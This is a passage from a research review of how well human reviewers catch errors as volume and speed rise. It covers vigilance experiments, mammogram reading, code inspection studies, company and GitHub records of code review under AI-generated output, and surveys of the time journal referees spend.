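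The most convincing explanation is that laboratory signals vanish and events come at a fixed speed. Mackworth's double jump was so brief that a moment's inattention was enough to miss it, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Donald Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detection does not fall when signals stay in view. The baggage study also supports this explanation, because its screeners did show a decrement when the images came fast.

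Other differences probably contribute. Volunteers in an experiment know that nobody will die if they miss a signal. Screening specialists must read at least 5,000 cases a year, and Fisk and Schneider found in 1981 that observers who had practised a task until it became automatic showed no decrement. But the type of display cannot be the only cause. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six laboratory studies in which 8 to 22 readers assessed between 27 and 100 medical cases. The later paper counts this as evidence of a decrement. The samples in the six studies were small and contained far more disease than a screening clinic sees.

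### From watching to reading an argument

A reviewer reading a paper is more like the mammogram reader than like Mackworth's observer. The text stays in front of her, she can reread a line, and she can stop when she is tired, so the half-hour limit that Mackworth recommended for watchkeeping has little bearing on her work. These experiments also don't adequately support the common advice to stop code review after 60 to 90 minutes. But someone who supervises an AI agent by watching its actions scroll past, ready to intervene, is much closer to Mackworth's observer. The agent sets the speed, and anything the supervisor misses soon disappears from view.

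Mammogram reading is a weaker comparison for the part of reviewing that requires understanding an argument. A screening specialist knows what she is looking for and has seen thousands of examples. Experts can sometimes judge within about a quarter of a second whether an image contains something abnormal, which may be why the English readers could speed up without missing more cancers. A flawed argument has no typical appearance, so to notice that something is missing, a reviewer has to work out what the study claims and what evidence the claim would need. If she spends a quarter less time on the paper, as the mammogram readers did on their later cases, she is most likely to skimp on this work.

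Reading an argument also puts a load on memory. To check whether a proof uses a term in the same sense on page 30 as on page 3, a reader has to compare the later use with the earlier one. Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity in tasks that required a similar comparison. Unlike his listeners, the reader can turn back, but she will do so only if she suspects that the meaning has changed.

For difficult material, a low detection rate from the start may matter more than a decline over time. In several experiments from the 1960s, observers monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decline in performance, but they missed many signals throughout. The medical journal referees missed most of the major errors even with only one paper to read. In the English screening data, the two readers and arbitration together caught about 81% of the cancers that came to light within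 three years. Shorter working sessions would probably prevent few of these misses, because even a rested referee has to know enough to recognise the error.

The prevalence effect is more likely to carry over to research review, because it occurs even when the image stays on the screen and the searcher decides when to move on. It might also do more harm there. The English readers could become stricter about recalls without much harm because they began by recalling so many healthy women. Journal referees already let most errors through, so they probably have less room to become stricter about what they flag. A reviewer who becomes more reluctant to raise doubtful points after passing forty sound outputs may let through real errors that she half noticed. An organisation could measure this by giving different reviewers the same flawed output, some at the start of a long run of sound ones and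 others near the end.

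## Measurements of code inspection speed and size

Since the 1970s, software engineers have recorded how fast reviewers read code, partly because the length of a program is easy to count. Most advice on how many lines a reviewer should read in an hour or in one sitting comes from these records. By contrast, none of the medical journal trials controlled how fast referees read, and the English mammogram readers set their own pace.

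### Fagan's inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal procedure that IBM used to check software before testing it. A team of about four people goes through the whole program. The team includes the program's designer, the programmer who wrote it, a tester and a moderator, who runs the inspection and ideally comes from an unrelated project.

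Each member first studies the material alone. The team then meets, and a reader paraphrases every piece of logic aloud while the others interrupt with questions. When they recognise an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reading continues. Nobody looks for solutions in the meeting, because Fagan thought a team works best with one objective. The programmer fixes the errors afterwards, and the moderator checks that none remain open. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all the material again.

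For operating-system code, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for individual study and 150 for the meeting, and he called both figures conservative. He advised at most two sessions a day of up to two hours each, because most teams found errors less efficiently after two hours and recovered after doing something else. At these speeds, four people working only on inspection would cover about 550 lines in eight hours. Inspecting 1,000 lines would take them about 59 hours of combined work, not counting time to fix errors.

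Much faster inspection worked well in one example from the same paper. In 1975 the insurer Aetna inspected a 4,439-line business program written in COBOL. The teams studied the code at 709 lines an hour and went through it in meetings at 539 lines an hour. Inspections of the design and the code together found 38 errors per thousand lines, and the first round of testing found another eight. Later tests and six months of use revealed no more, so Fagan credited the inspections with finding 82% of the errors. The 82% leaves out any errors that were never found, and Fagan, who invented the method, chose the example. Still, the example suggests that a safe inspection speed depends heavily on the kind of code.

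About half of the errors that Aetna's teams found were logic errors, and most of these were omissions. To help inspectors find omissions, Fagan gave them lists of questions, such as whether the program tests every default value. The teams knew which missing parts to look for because earlier inspections had shown what programmers tend to forget, whereas a reviewer of a new kind of research has no such list.

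### Programmers who reviewed their own code

Formal inspection never became common in industry. Developers and organisations complained about the time it took, according to *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*. Programmers can instead review their own work before anyone else sees it, which takes less time. The Personal Software Process, a training method, teaches them to do this and to record the time they spend and the faults they find at each stage.

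Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used these records to study the effect of review speed in two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Better programmers might both review more slowly and find more of their faults, so Kemerer and Paulk controlled for each developer's ability, using regression and mixed models, which allow for differences between individuals. The review rate still affected the share of faults removed. At 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found nearly two thirds of the faults in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

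Kemerer and Paulk found that the rate already recommended, 200 lines an hour, was effective. Their result does not imply that detection drops suddenly just above that rate. The programmers chose their own speeds, so the controls may not have removed every other difference between slow and fast reviews.

The programmers' detection rates are about twice those of the medical referees, but they had an easier job. They knew what their code should do, and they reviewed it before compiling it, so their totals include mistakes that the compiler would have caught. The totals also exclude faults that nobody ever found. Self-review is probably weakest when the programmer has misunderstood the task, because she is likely to misunderstand it again during the review.

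In his dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) found that programmers' ability affected the quality of their software but their years of experience did not. He also found that teams could hold reviews consistently and still read faster than the recommended rate.

### The Cisco study

Many software teams limit reviewers to 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes. These numbers come from a study at Cisco Systems, which AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a conferencing program, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines.

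Smart Bear Software, which ran the study, sells the review tool the developers used and has since cited the study in its marketing. The reviews were much lighter than Fagan's. The company's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that they involved no meetings or printouts. Reviewers typed comments next to the code in a web page, and the tool recorded how long the reviews took.

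Smart Bear judged the reviews by the number of faults found per thousand lines. This number was highest for reviews under 200 lines, fell steeply for longer ones, and was also lower for fast reviews. Conley (2009), in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post on the full study, quotes the finding that 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour were below average on this measure.

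The study has no detection rates because nobody knew how many faults the code contained. Its counts of faults found come from a random sample of 300 reviews. Smart Bear's analysts read the discussions in these reviews because the company did not fully trust the faults logged in the tool. They counted as a fault any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, and they found none in 61% of the sampled reviews.

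### Why faults per thousand lines can mislead

Suppose that a reviewer finds three faults in every session, however much code she reads:

| Lines in the session | Faults found | Faults per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 15 |
| 400 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 600 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 |

Each row divides the same three faults by a larger number, so the last column falls by four fifths even though her skill never changes. It drops steeply at first and then levels off. Nothing special happens at 200 to 400 lines, though someone looking for a limit on a chart would probably place it there.

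Conley reports that reviewers at Cisco found faults at a fairly constant rate, typically around 15 an hour, whatever the size of the review. The rate was below 20 an hour in 94% of reviews.

Whether the reviewer in the table misses a larger share of faults in long sessions depends on how many faults the code contains, which Smart Bear did not know. If every thousand lines contain 20 faults, she finds three out of four in the short session (75%) and three out of 20 in the longest (15%). But long changes may have fewer faults per line because they consist mostly of routine edits, such as renaming something throughout a program. If the 1,000 lines also contain only four faults, she finds 75% of them in both sessions. Even if her detection rate does fall to 15%, the cause may be that she gave each line a fifth of the time. In that case, she could avoid the drop by reviewing the 1,000 lines over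 five sessions.

The speed chart has the same problem, because the number of lines affects both the speed and the fault count per line. Finding faults may also slow a review, rather than slow reading leading to more faults found. Suppose two reviewers each read 200 lines at 600 lines an hour, which takes 20 minutes. One finds nothing. The other finds two faults and spends ten minutes writing up each, so she finishes in 40 minutes and the tool records 300 lines an hour. The chart shows a slow, effective reviewer and a fast, ineffective one, although they read with equal care.

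Even less evidence supports the limit of 60 to 90 minutes. AgileConnection's article calculates the one-hour limit by dividing a maximum of 400 lines by a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour, then treats that limit's agreement with other research as support for the whole study. A figure calculated from the other two limits can't confirm them. According to Conley, the study also claims that detection plummets after about an hour, which is hard to reconcile with a constant number of faults found per hour.

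In about 15% of the reviews at Cisco, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found almost no faults in these reviews. Smart Bear's analysts thought that writing the notes may have led authors to find their own mistakes, or that the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed to. After reading 300 such reviews, the analysts favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code. Conley was more inclined to believe the second. He wanted to know how often reviewers found faults in annotated lines, but the study does not include that figure. The question matters for AI agents, which can easily attach a fluent explanation to everything they submit.

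### Preparation time and document size

Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues had already noted the problem with dividing by size in a footnote to *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (1999). They warned that an earlier study of code inspections had used size on both sides of its equation. They avoided this in their own analysis by predicting the number of faults found, without dividing by size.

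Their data came from 340 reviews at a Lucent Technologies site in Nuremberg that developed optical networking equipment. They used path analysis, a set of linked regressions, to separate the effect of a document's size from that of the time reviewers spent preparing alone. The table gives standardised coefficients, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that when the factor rises by one standard deviation, the number of faults found rises by half a standard deviation, with both on a logarithmic scale.

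| Material | Reviews | Effect of preparation time | Total effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 145 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Designs | 94 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Code | 101 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

Laitenberger and colleagues report that code size had no significant effect on the number of faults found once the analysis accounted for preparation time. They also report ceiling effects throughout, with each extra hour of preparation yielding fewer additional faults than the one before.

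The Nuremberg code reviews were much faster than recommended. The median review covered 1,450 lines and took eight person-hours, usually split among three reviewers. If half of that time went on preparation and every reviewer read all the code, each read roughly 1,100 lines an hour. The median review found 14 faults, so the teams were clearly looking at the code, although AgileConnection's article suggests that anyone reading faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at all. They may have missed many more faults.

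These results are the best evidence that time matters more than length, although they share some weaknesses with the Cisco results. Part of the link between preparation time and faults found may exist because reviewers who find more faults need longer to write them down. Preparation time is also added up across the whole team, so it partly reflects team size. In Laitenberger and colleagues' analysis, preparation time per reviewer explained 29% of the variation in faults found in code and 49% in specifications.

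### The experiment on team size

Fagan recommended four people per inspection. If two people found as many faults, an organisation could inspect twice as much code with the same staff. Porter, Siy and colleagues tested this on a real product, a compiler for telephone-switch software that another group at Lucent was writing (*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, 1997).

The experiment lasted 18 months and covered 88 inspections. Whenever a programmer finished a unit of code, about 300 lines on average, Porter and colleagues picked reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They also decided at random whether the team would have one, two or four reviewers, and whether a second team would inspect the same code. In some of the two-team inspections, the programmer had to fix the faults the first team found before the second team began. The researchers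 did not know how many faults the code contained, so they too measured faults found per thousand lines. Random assignment makes this measure much more reliable than it was at Cisco, because long or unusually clean units were equally likely to go to any kind of team.

According to the abstract, none of these choices significantly affected detection. Two reviewers did as well as four, and splitting four reviewers into two teams did not help. In the detailed results, however, lone reviewers found fewer faults than pairs. The researchers stopped using single-reviewer inspections after seven, to avoid putting the product at risk.

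The finding that pairs did as well as teams of four is uncertain because it rests on only 26 inspections by pairs and 13 by teams of four. When planning the experiment, the researchers simulated code with 53 to 107 faults per thousand lines and concluded that they could detect small differences between teams. In the real inspections, the teams found a median of 12 faults per thousand lines. Either the teams caught only a small share of the faults, or the code had far fewer than the researchers assumed, in which case the experiment was less sensitive than they expected.

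Reviewers rarely found the same faults when they prepared separately, and the median overlap between members of a team was zero. Porter and colleagues had planned to estimate the total number of faults by comparing reviewers' lists, but they dropped the method because it doesn't work when the lists have nothing in common. A team found only three or four faults in a typical unit, and two people who each notice one or two will often notice different ones. This may explain the apparent conflict with Cole's experiment, in which most readers missed the same discrepancies.

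If reviewers found different faults, four should have found more than two did. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams lost this advantage in the meeting, where they dismissed more of the points members had raised, possibly including real faults. The meetings still had some value, because reviewers first found about 30% of the faults there.

### False alarms and waiting time

In Porter's experiment, only 13% of the points reviewers noted during preparation were real faults, so somebody had to consider nearly eight points for each real fault. About half were false alarms, and the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance. The meetings removed some of these, but real faults still made up only 18% of the points the teams recorded.

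Cisco's reviewers appear more productive than Porter's, with an average of 32 faults per thousand lines against 12, partly because Smart Bear counted any change that a review prompted. If Porter and colleagues had counted every change too, their figure would have been roughly 50.

Reviewers and authors spent a median of 22 working hours per thousand lines on preparation and meetings, or between six and seven hours for a typical unit. The median time from the request for an inspection to the last repair was 21 working days, most of it spent waiting for a meeting or for the author to start the repairs. When two-person teams inspected in sequence, with repairs in between, the wait for the final meeting rose from about 10 working days to 20. A major release of Lucent's switch software needed around 1,500 inspections for half a million lines of new and changed code, or 11,000 working hours at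 22 hours per thousand lines.

Porter, Siy and colleagues later looked for other sources of variation. Laitenberger and colleagues report that the individual reviewers, the authors and the units of code all made a significant difference. An organisation may therefore gain more from choosing its reviewers well than from rearranging its meetings. The wide differences between the medical journal referees are consistent with this.

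### Which limits hold up

The studies imply very different safe speeds:

| Source | Material | Lines per hour | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan, recommended rate | Operating-system code | 125 alone, 150 in meetings | No figure for this rate |
| Fagan, Aetna | Business program | 709 alone, 539 in meetings | 82% of known errors, including design |
| Kemerer and Paulk | Programmers' own code | 200 or less | Over half of known code faults |
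| AgileConnection | Conferencing software | 400 to 500 at most | Share unknown |
| Laitenberger and colleagues | Networking software | Roughly 1,100 (estimated) | Share unknown |

There is good evidence that people find more faults when they spend more time on each line. Kemerer and Paulk found this after controlling for ability, and Laitenberger and colleagues found it for three kinds of document. The size of the effect is uncertain because reviewers chose their own speed in all of these studies. A better test would give many reviewers the same code with planted faults and randomly assign each a time limit.

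The limits on lines per hour and lines per session are useful rules of thumb, but defect detection doesn't collapse when reviewers exceed them. A limit of 200 lines an hour is a sensible default for difficult code, and a team that reads routine code at 500 lines an hour may miss few additional defects. The advice to stop after an hour rests mostly on a calculation by Smart Bear, and the attention experiments give it little support. Fagan's two-hour limit has a somewhat better basis, since it came from observing inspection teams. The case for a second reviewer is stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment, though a small one.

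Lines per hour has no obvious equivalent for a research paper. The closest comparison in these studies is probably Lucent's specification reviews, because a specification is a written document whose readers have to notice what the writer left out. Preparation time also had its strongest effect in those reviews. The median specification was 24 pages, and its review took seven working hours in total. At that rate, a 12-page paper would need three and a half hours, nearly twice as long as the *BMJ* referees spent on a manuscript. Even that may be too little, since nobody knows how many faults the Lucent reviewers missed.

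## Company and open-source records of code review as volume rises

Lucent's inspectors each had a few hundred lines to check and a meeting to discuss them. AI coding tools now let programmers write far more code than that arrangement could handle. Companies and open-source projects record who reviewed each change, and these records show how reviewers have coped. The most detailed account, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analyses 196,212 pull requests opened between January 2024 and April 2026 by developers at a company that set out to double its output.

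### A company that tried to double its output

The company, which He and colleagues do not name, sells customer support software to businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

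The records cover 802 developers. Those who used AI started at different times, and 113 developers in the main analysis never used it. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 25 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22. Her output rose by 25% and theirs by 10%, so the method would attribute a rise of about 14% to AI (1.25 / 1.10 ≈ 1.14).

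On this basis, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as she used it more, reaching roughly 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The method assumes that without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same path as their colleagues'. This is plausible because their output was flat in the months before they adopted. But the size of the effect is uncertain, since two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Causation could also run partly the other way in the growth after the first jump, since productive developers use the tools more.

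The figures on review are weaker evidence of cause. They are totals for one company, with no comparison group, and He and colleagues present them only as a description. The surge in pull requests may have forced reviewers to change their habits, but the company also chose to introduce AI reviewers, and late in the period it began to approve some changes automatically.

### Where the extra pull requests went

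The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. *Substantive review*, which He and colleagues define as human review with a written comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. *Silent approvals*, in which a person approves without writing anything, stayed at about half.

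The percentages alone do not show how much the totals changed, so the table applies the company's shares to a starting volume of 100 pull requests. The results are approximate because the shares are rounded and may not cover exactly the same months as the growth figure.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
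| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the number of lines she had to review more than doubled.

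The reviewers did three commented reviews a month alongside their other work, and they could probably have done more. They were also programmers, who were writing about twice as many pull requests themselves, and nobody had asked them to comment on more. A few colleagues reviewed far more than the median. A company that paid them mainly to review would probably get more careful review from them.

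### Approving without comment

An approval without comments does not show whether the reviewer read the code. She may have studied it and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have raised every point she would have made. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found evidence that some of these approvals follow careful review and others do not. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company.

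In the survey, 38% of those who answered a question about coping said they had become more selective about which comments to leave, for instance by ignoring minor issues. A fall in comments could therefore overstate the fall in attention. But 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% said, this had happened more often, while 19% said less often. One interviewee said of developers waiting for his review, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those who struggle with review may have been more likely to answer.

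Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same drift among open-source reviewers. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review in reviewers' first reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

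Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were approving more out of habit. They point out that approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, and that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who finds a change acceptable has less to write about it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the higher approval rate may have been justified, since the agents improved during 2025 and the study had no measure of code quality.

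The pattern does resemble the growing reluctance of observers in the attention experiments, but nobody knows how many faults the GitHub reviewers let through.

### Handing review to software

At He's company, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, passing the share with a human review within months of the mandate. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were as likely as the others to receive a human review, and after the mandate they received about 9% more human comments. The fall in human review therefore seems to have affected code in general, not AI-labeled code in particular.

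Open-source projects show a similar division of labour, although the overall figure exaggerates it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. But many of these came from projects with no human-written pull requests in the sample, and some such projects may rarely review anything. In projects with both kinds, 29% of the AI-written pull requests and 35% of the human-written ones received no review. By the paper's counts, at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

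The content of those reviews differed more. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written ones. If these instructions and messages to other automated tools are excluded, people wrote about 0.43 comments per AI-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks", so even fewer comments assessed the code. A project could report that people took part in reviewing its AI-written code when much of what they did was tell an agent what to do next.

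Other evidence suggests that people spend more effort reviewing AI-written code once they engage with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong et al.'s analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds at their company.

AI has not obviously made the work of reviewing manageable. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than people who did not. This is probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, so the comparison cannot show whether they would have coped worse without it. Nearly half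 (46%) said that at least half the time they worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, tells its AI agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from Debian, an open-source operating system project, require human review of every pull request. The company described by He was between these positions and moved towards StrongDM's as code volume grew.

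### Letting the queue grow

Reviewers who neither skim nor delegate fall behind. At He's company, the time between a developer first saving work on a change and the change being merged or closed grew during 2025. At the peak, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours. This figure fell in early 2026, which might suggest that reviewers had caught up.

Among pull requests that received written human comments, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, down from about 114 at the peak but up from 63 before the increase. The overall figure improved because the company sent fewer pull requests through this kind of review. A manager who watched only the average delay would have thought the problem was being solved, although careful review was still slower than before.

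AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, after adjusting for size, author and month. They did not need more rounds of revision, so the delay probably did not come from rework. On GitHub, Yu and colleagues found that reviewers took a median of 3.9 hours to respond to an agent's pull request in the earlier period and 13.5 hours in the later one. These response times include time when nobody was looking at the code, and the researchers think most of the increase came from waiting.

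Some delay is deliberate, since 41% of respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey said that they now look at a pull request first to decide whether to review it in depth, wait for the author to improve it or skip it. In the same survey, 34% said that they were setting aside more time for review, and 28% of those asked about current problems said that reviewing affected their other duties at least half the time. The most popular remedy was to make authors check their own work before requesting review. The Personal Software Process taught the same practice, but it may work less well when the author has not written the code. Authors were now more often unable to explain a change according to 49% of respondents, while 26% said that this happened less often.

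### Why steady revert rates are weak reassurance

If reviewers were missing more faults, the company might have had to undo more changes or repair them soon after merging. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality on either measure. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. After merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature there. The excess of fixes over features was only 0.3 percentage points, well within what chance would produce.

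This is plausible because many of the human reviews that disappeared may have been catching little, as at Cisco, where most of the sampled reviews found no faults. The AI reviewers may have caught some of the faults that people no longer looked for. The changes that the company let through without human review may also have been mostly low-risk.

A revert records a fault only after somebody notices it. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, of which 50 contain a serious fault, and developers notice and revert 20 of them. The revert rate is 2%. A year later it merges 3,000 changes a month, of which 240 contain a serious fault because reviewers now miss more. Fewer people have read the code, so developers notice and revert only a quarter of the faulty changes, or 60, instead of two fifths. The revert rate is still 2%, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 30 to 180.

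The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. In Newman and colleagues' study, interviewees said that people no longer had time to read and understand the code as it changed. If so, the company becomes less able to notice faults while letting more of them through.

The follow-up test counts only fixes that the original author makes within 7 or 14 days, so it misses faults that are found later or that a colleague repairs. It does not distinguish fixes to the earlier change from unrelated fixes. Developers may also have been more likely to apply the AI label to safer changes.

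He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer at the company opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes might have cleared a backlog of old faults, which would be a benefit of AI, or repaired faults in new code, which would be less reassuring. The company's bug-tracking records could help settle this, but He and colleagues did not have them.

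### Does less review lead to more defects?

Earlier research tried to measure directly whether poorly reviewed code fails more often. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and the imaging tools VTK and ITK. For each component in a release, they calculated the share of changes that had been reviewed and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They used regression to adjust for other predictors of defects, such as a component's size, its earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it.

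Components with lower review coverage tended to have more defects, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted at least one defect in a typical component when less than 60% of its changes had been reviewed. This threshold is less precise than it sounds because McIntosh and colleagues rounded any predicted fraction of a defect up to one.

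Review without discussion was more consistently linked to defects. McIntosh and colleagues looked only at components whose changes had all been reviewed, and counted the changes that reviewers had approved without any comment from the rest of the team, which is close to what He and colleagues call silent approval. Components with more such changes had more defects in all three releases that they could test. Changes approved faster than the recommended 200 lines an hour predicted defects in only one of them.

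These relationships have not held up well, so they are weak evidence that He's company should expect trouble. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reran the analysis on the original Qt data and repeated it on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed from one release to the next and depended heavily on which other variables the analysts included. Models without review measures predicted defects as well or better. The reliable predictors were a component's earlier defects, its size and who had worked on it. Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

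Krutauz and colleagues then mapped how all the variables related to one another and found no direct link between review and later defects. Changes approved without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, and such files went on to have more. In their analysis, the lack of discussion did not cause the later defects.

This result weakens the 2014 finding considerably, but it doesn't show that review is useless. Poor review may have caused some of the earlier defects, so adjusting for them may remove part of the effect the analysts were trying to measure. Krutauz and colleagues also tested reviewers' participation, speed and knowledge of the code, but not review coverage. Chrome requires a review of every change, and about nine in ten Qt components had full coverage, so neither project's data can show what happens when a third of the changes go unreviewed.

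Other studies still link review to quality. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes one by Thompson and Wagner, who found fewer issues, including security issues, in projects with more review coverage and participation. It also cites findings that defects after release were more likely when reviewers had less reviewing experience or knew the project less well. At He's company, the number of reviewers grew by half in little more than a year. Some of the new reviewers had presumably reviewed little before, so review capacity may have grown by less than half.

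## Surveys of how long referees spend and how much they are asked to read

Researchers who want to know how long refereeing takes mostly have to ask referees, because a referee reads the manuscript in her own time and sends the journal only a report. Code review tools, by contrast, log when a reviewer opens a change and when she approves it.

### Hours per review

*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) cites three surveys of how long referees spend on a review. In 2008, referees reported an average of 8.5 hours per review. In 2009, 3,597 referees reported an average of 6 hours for their most recent review. A 2016 survey found a median of 5 hours. Part of the gap may arise because the 2016 figure is a median, which a few very long reviews affect much less than an average.

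Other figures are lower. *Being critical and constructive* (Akers, 2017), a guide for new referees, cites an average of 2.7 hours at a public health journal. The *BMJ* referees in the training trial averaged about two hours or less on papers chosen to suit non-specialists.

Referees typically report spending between two hours and a working day on a manuscript, but these self-reports give only a rough idea of the work involved. Someone who recalls a review weeks later has to guess how long it took, and Aczel and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how much they work. Referees may also disagree about whether looking up related work counts. Even an accurate figure would not distinguish time spent checking a calculation from time spent polishing comments. The only objective trace of the work that Aczel and colleagues found was the length of the reports, about 390 words on average,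 which they could not convert into hours.

Conferences could at least reduce the memory problem by asking referees earlier how long they spent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2021 review form of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The form had a compulsory field for the hours spent on each paper.

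The surveys also predate AI writing tools. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed 1,486 people who had worked on the reviews for ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Half of the reviewers had used an AI language model for reviewing. Of those, 76% said it reduced the time they spent, and 12.5% said it increased it. These are self-reports too, and the conference's best-rated reviewers were overrepresented, but they suggest that the older figures may now be too high for this field.

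### From six hours to 130 million

Aczel and colleagues used the surveys to estimate how long referees around the world spent on journal articles in 2020.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 4,701,988 | Count from Dimensions, a database of about 87,000 journals |
| Share of reviewed submissions that journals accept | 55% | Assumption |
| Submissions rejected after review | 3,847,081 | 4,701,988 ÷ 55 × 45 |
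| Reviews per accepted article | 3 | Assumption: two in the first round, one in the second |
| Reviews per rejected submission | 2 | Assumption |
| Total reviews | 21,800,126 | 4,701,988 × 3 + 3,847,081 × 2 |
| Hours per review | 6 | Assumption based on the surveys |
| Total hours | About 130.8 million | 21,800,126 × 6 |

Only the first figure is a count. The 55% and the numbers of reviews come from Publons, a service that records referees' work, and Publons based the numbers of reviews on its general knowledge of the industry. Aczel and colleagues tested the 55% against a rough picture in which editors reject 45 of every 100 submissions without review, reject 25 after review and accept 30, values they call "undoubtedly speculative".

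The total is equivalent to about 74,000 people refereeing full time, at the 1,767 working hours a year that the paper uses for the United States. It depends heavily on the surveys' estimates of time per review, and would be 109 million hours at 5 hours per review or 185 million at 8.5. Aczel and colleagues believe that their figure is too low, mainly because Dimensions does not include every journal. However, they also count second-round reviews at six hours each, which they acknowledge is probably too high. If the 4.7 million second-round reviews took two hours each, the total would fall to about 112 million hours.

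### Why 4.73 reviews a year is not a limit

Aczel and colleagues also report that the average reviewer completes 4.73 reviews a year. At six hours each, that is about 28 hours, or less than 2% of a working year. The number is small because refereeing is rarely paid and researchers fit it around their jobs, so they can decline requests. It also depends on whom editors ask, and editors favour senior researchers they already know. A person hired to review full time could complete nearly 300 six-hour reviews a year, though the studies of long radiology shifts give reason to doubt that the last review of the day would be as good as the first.

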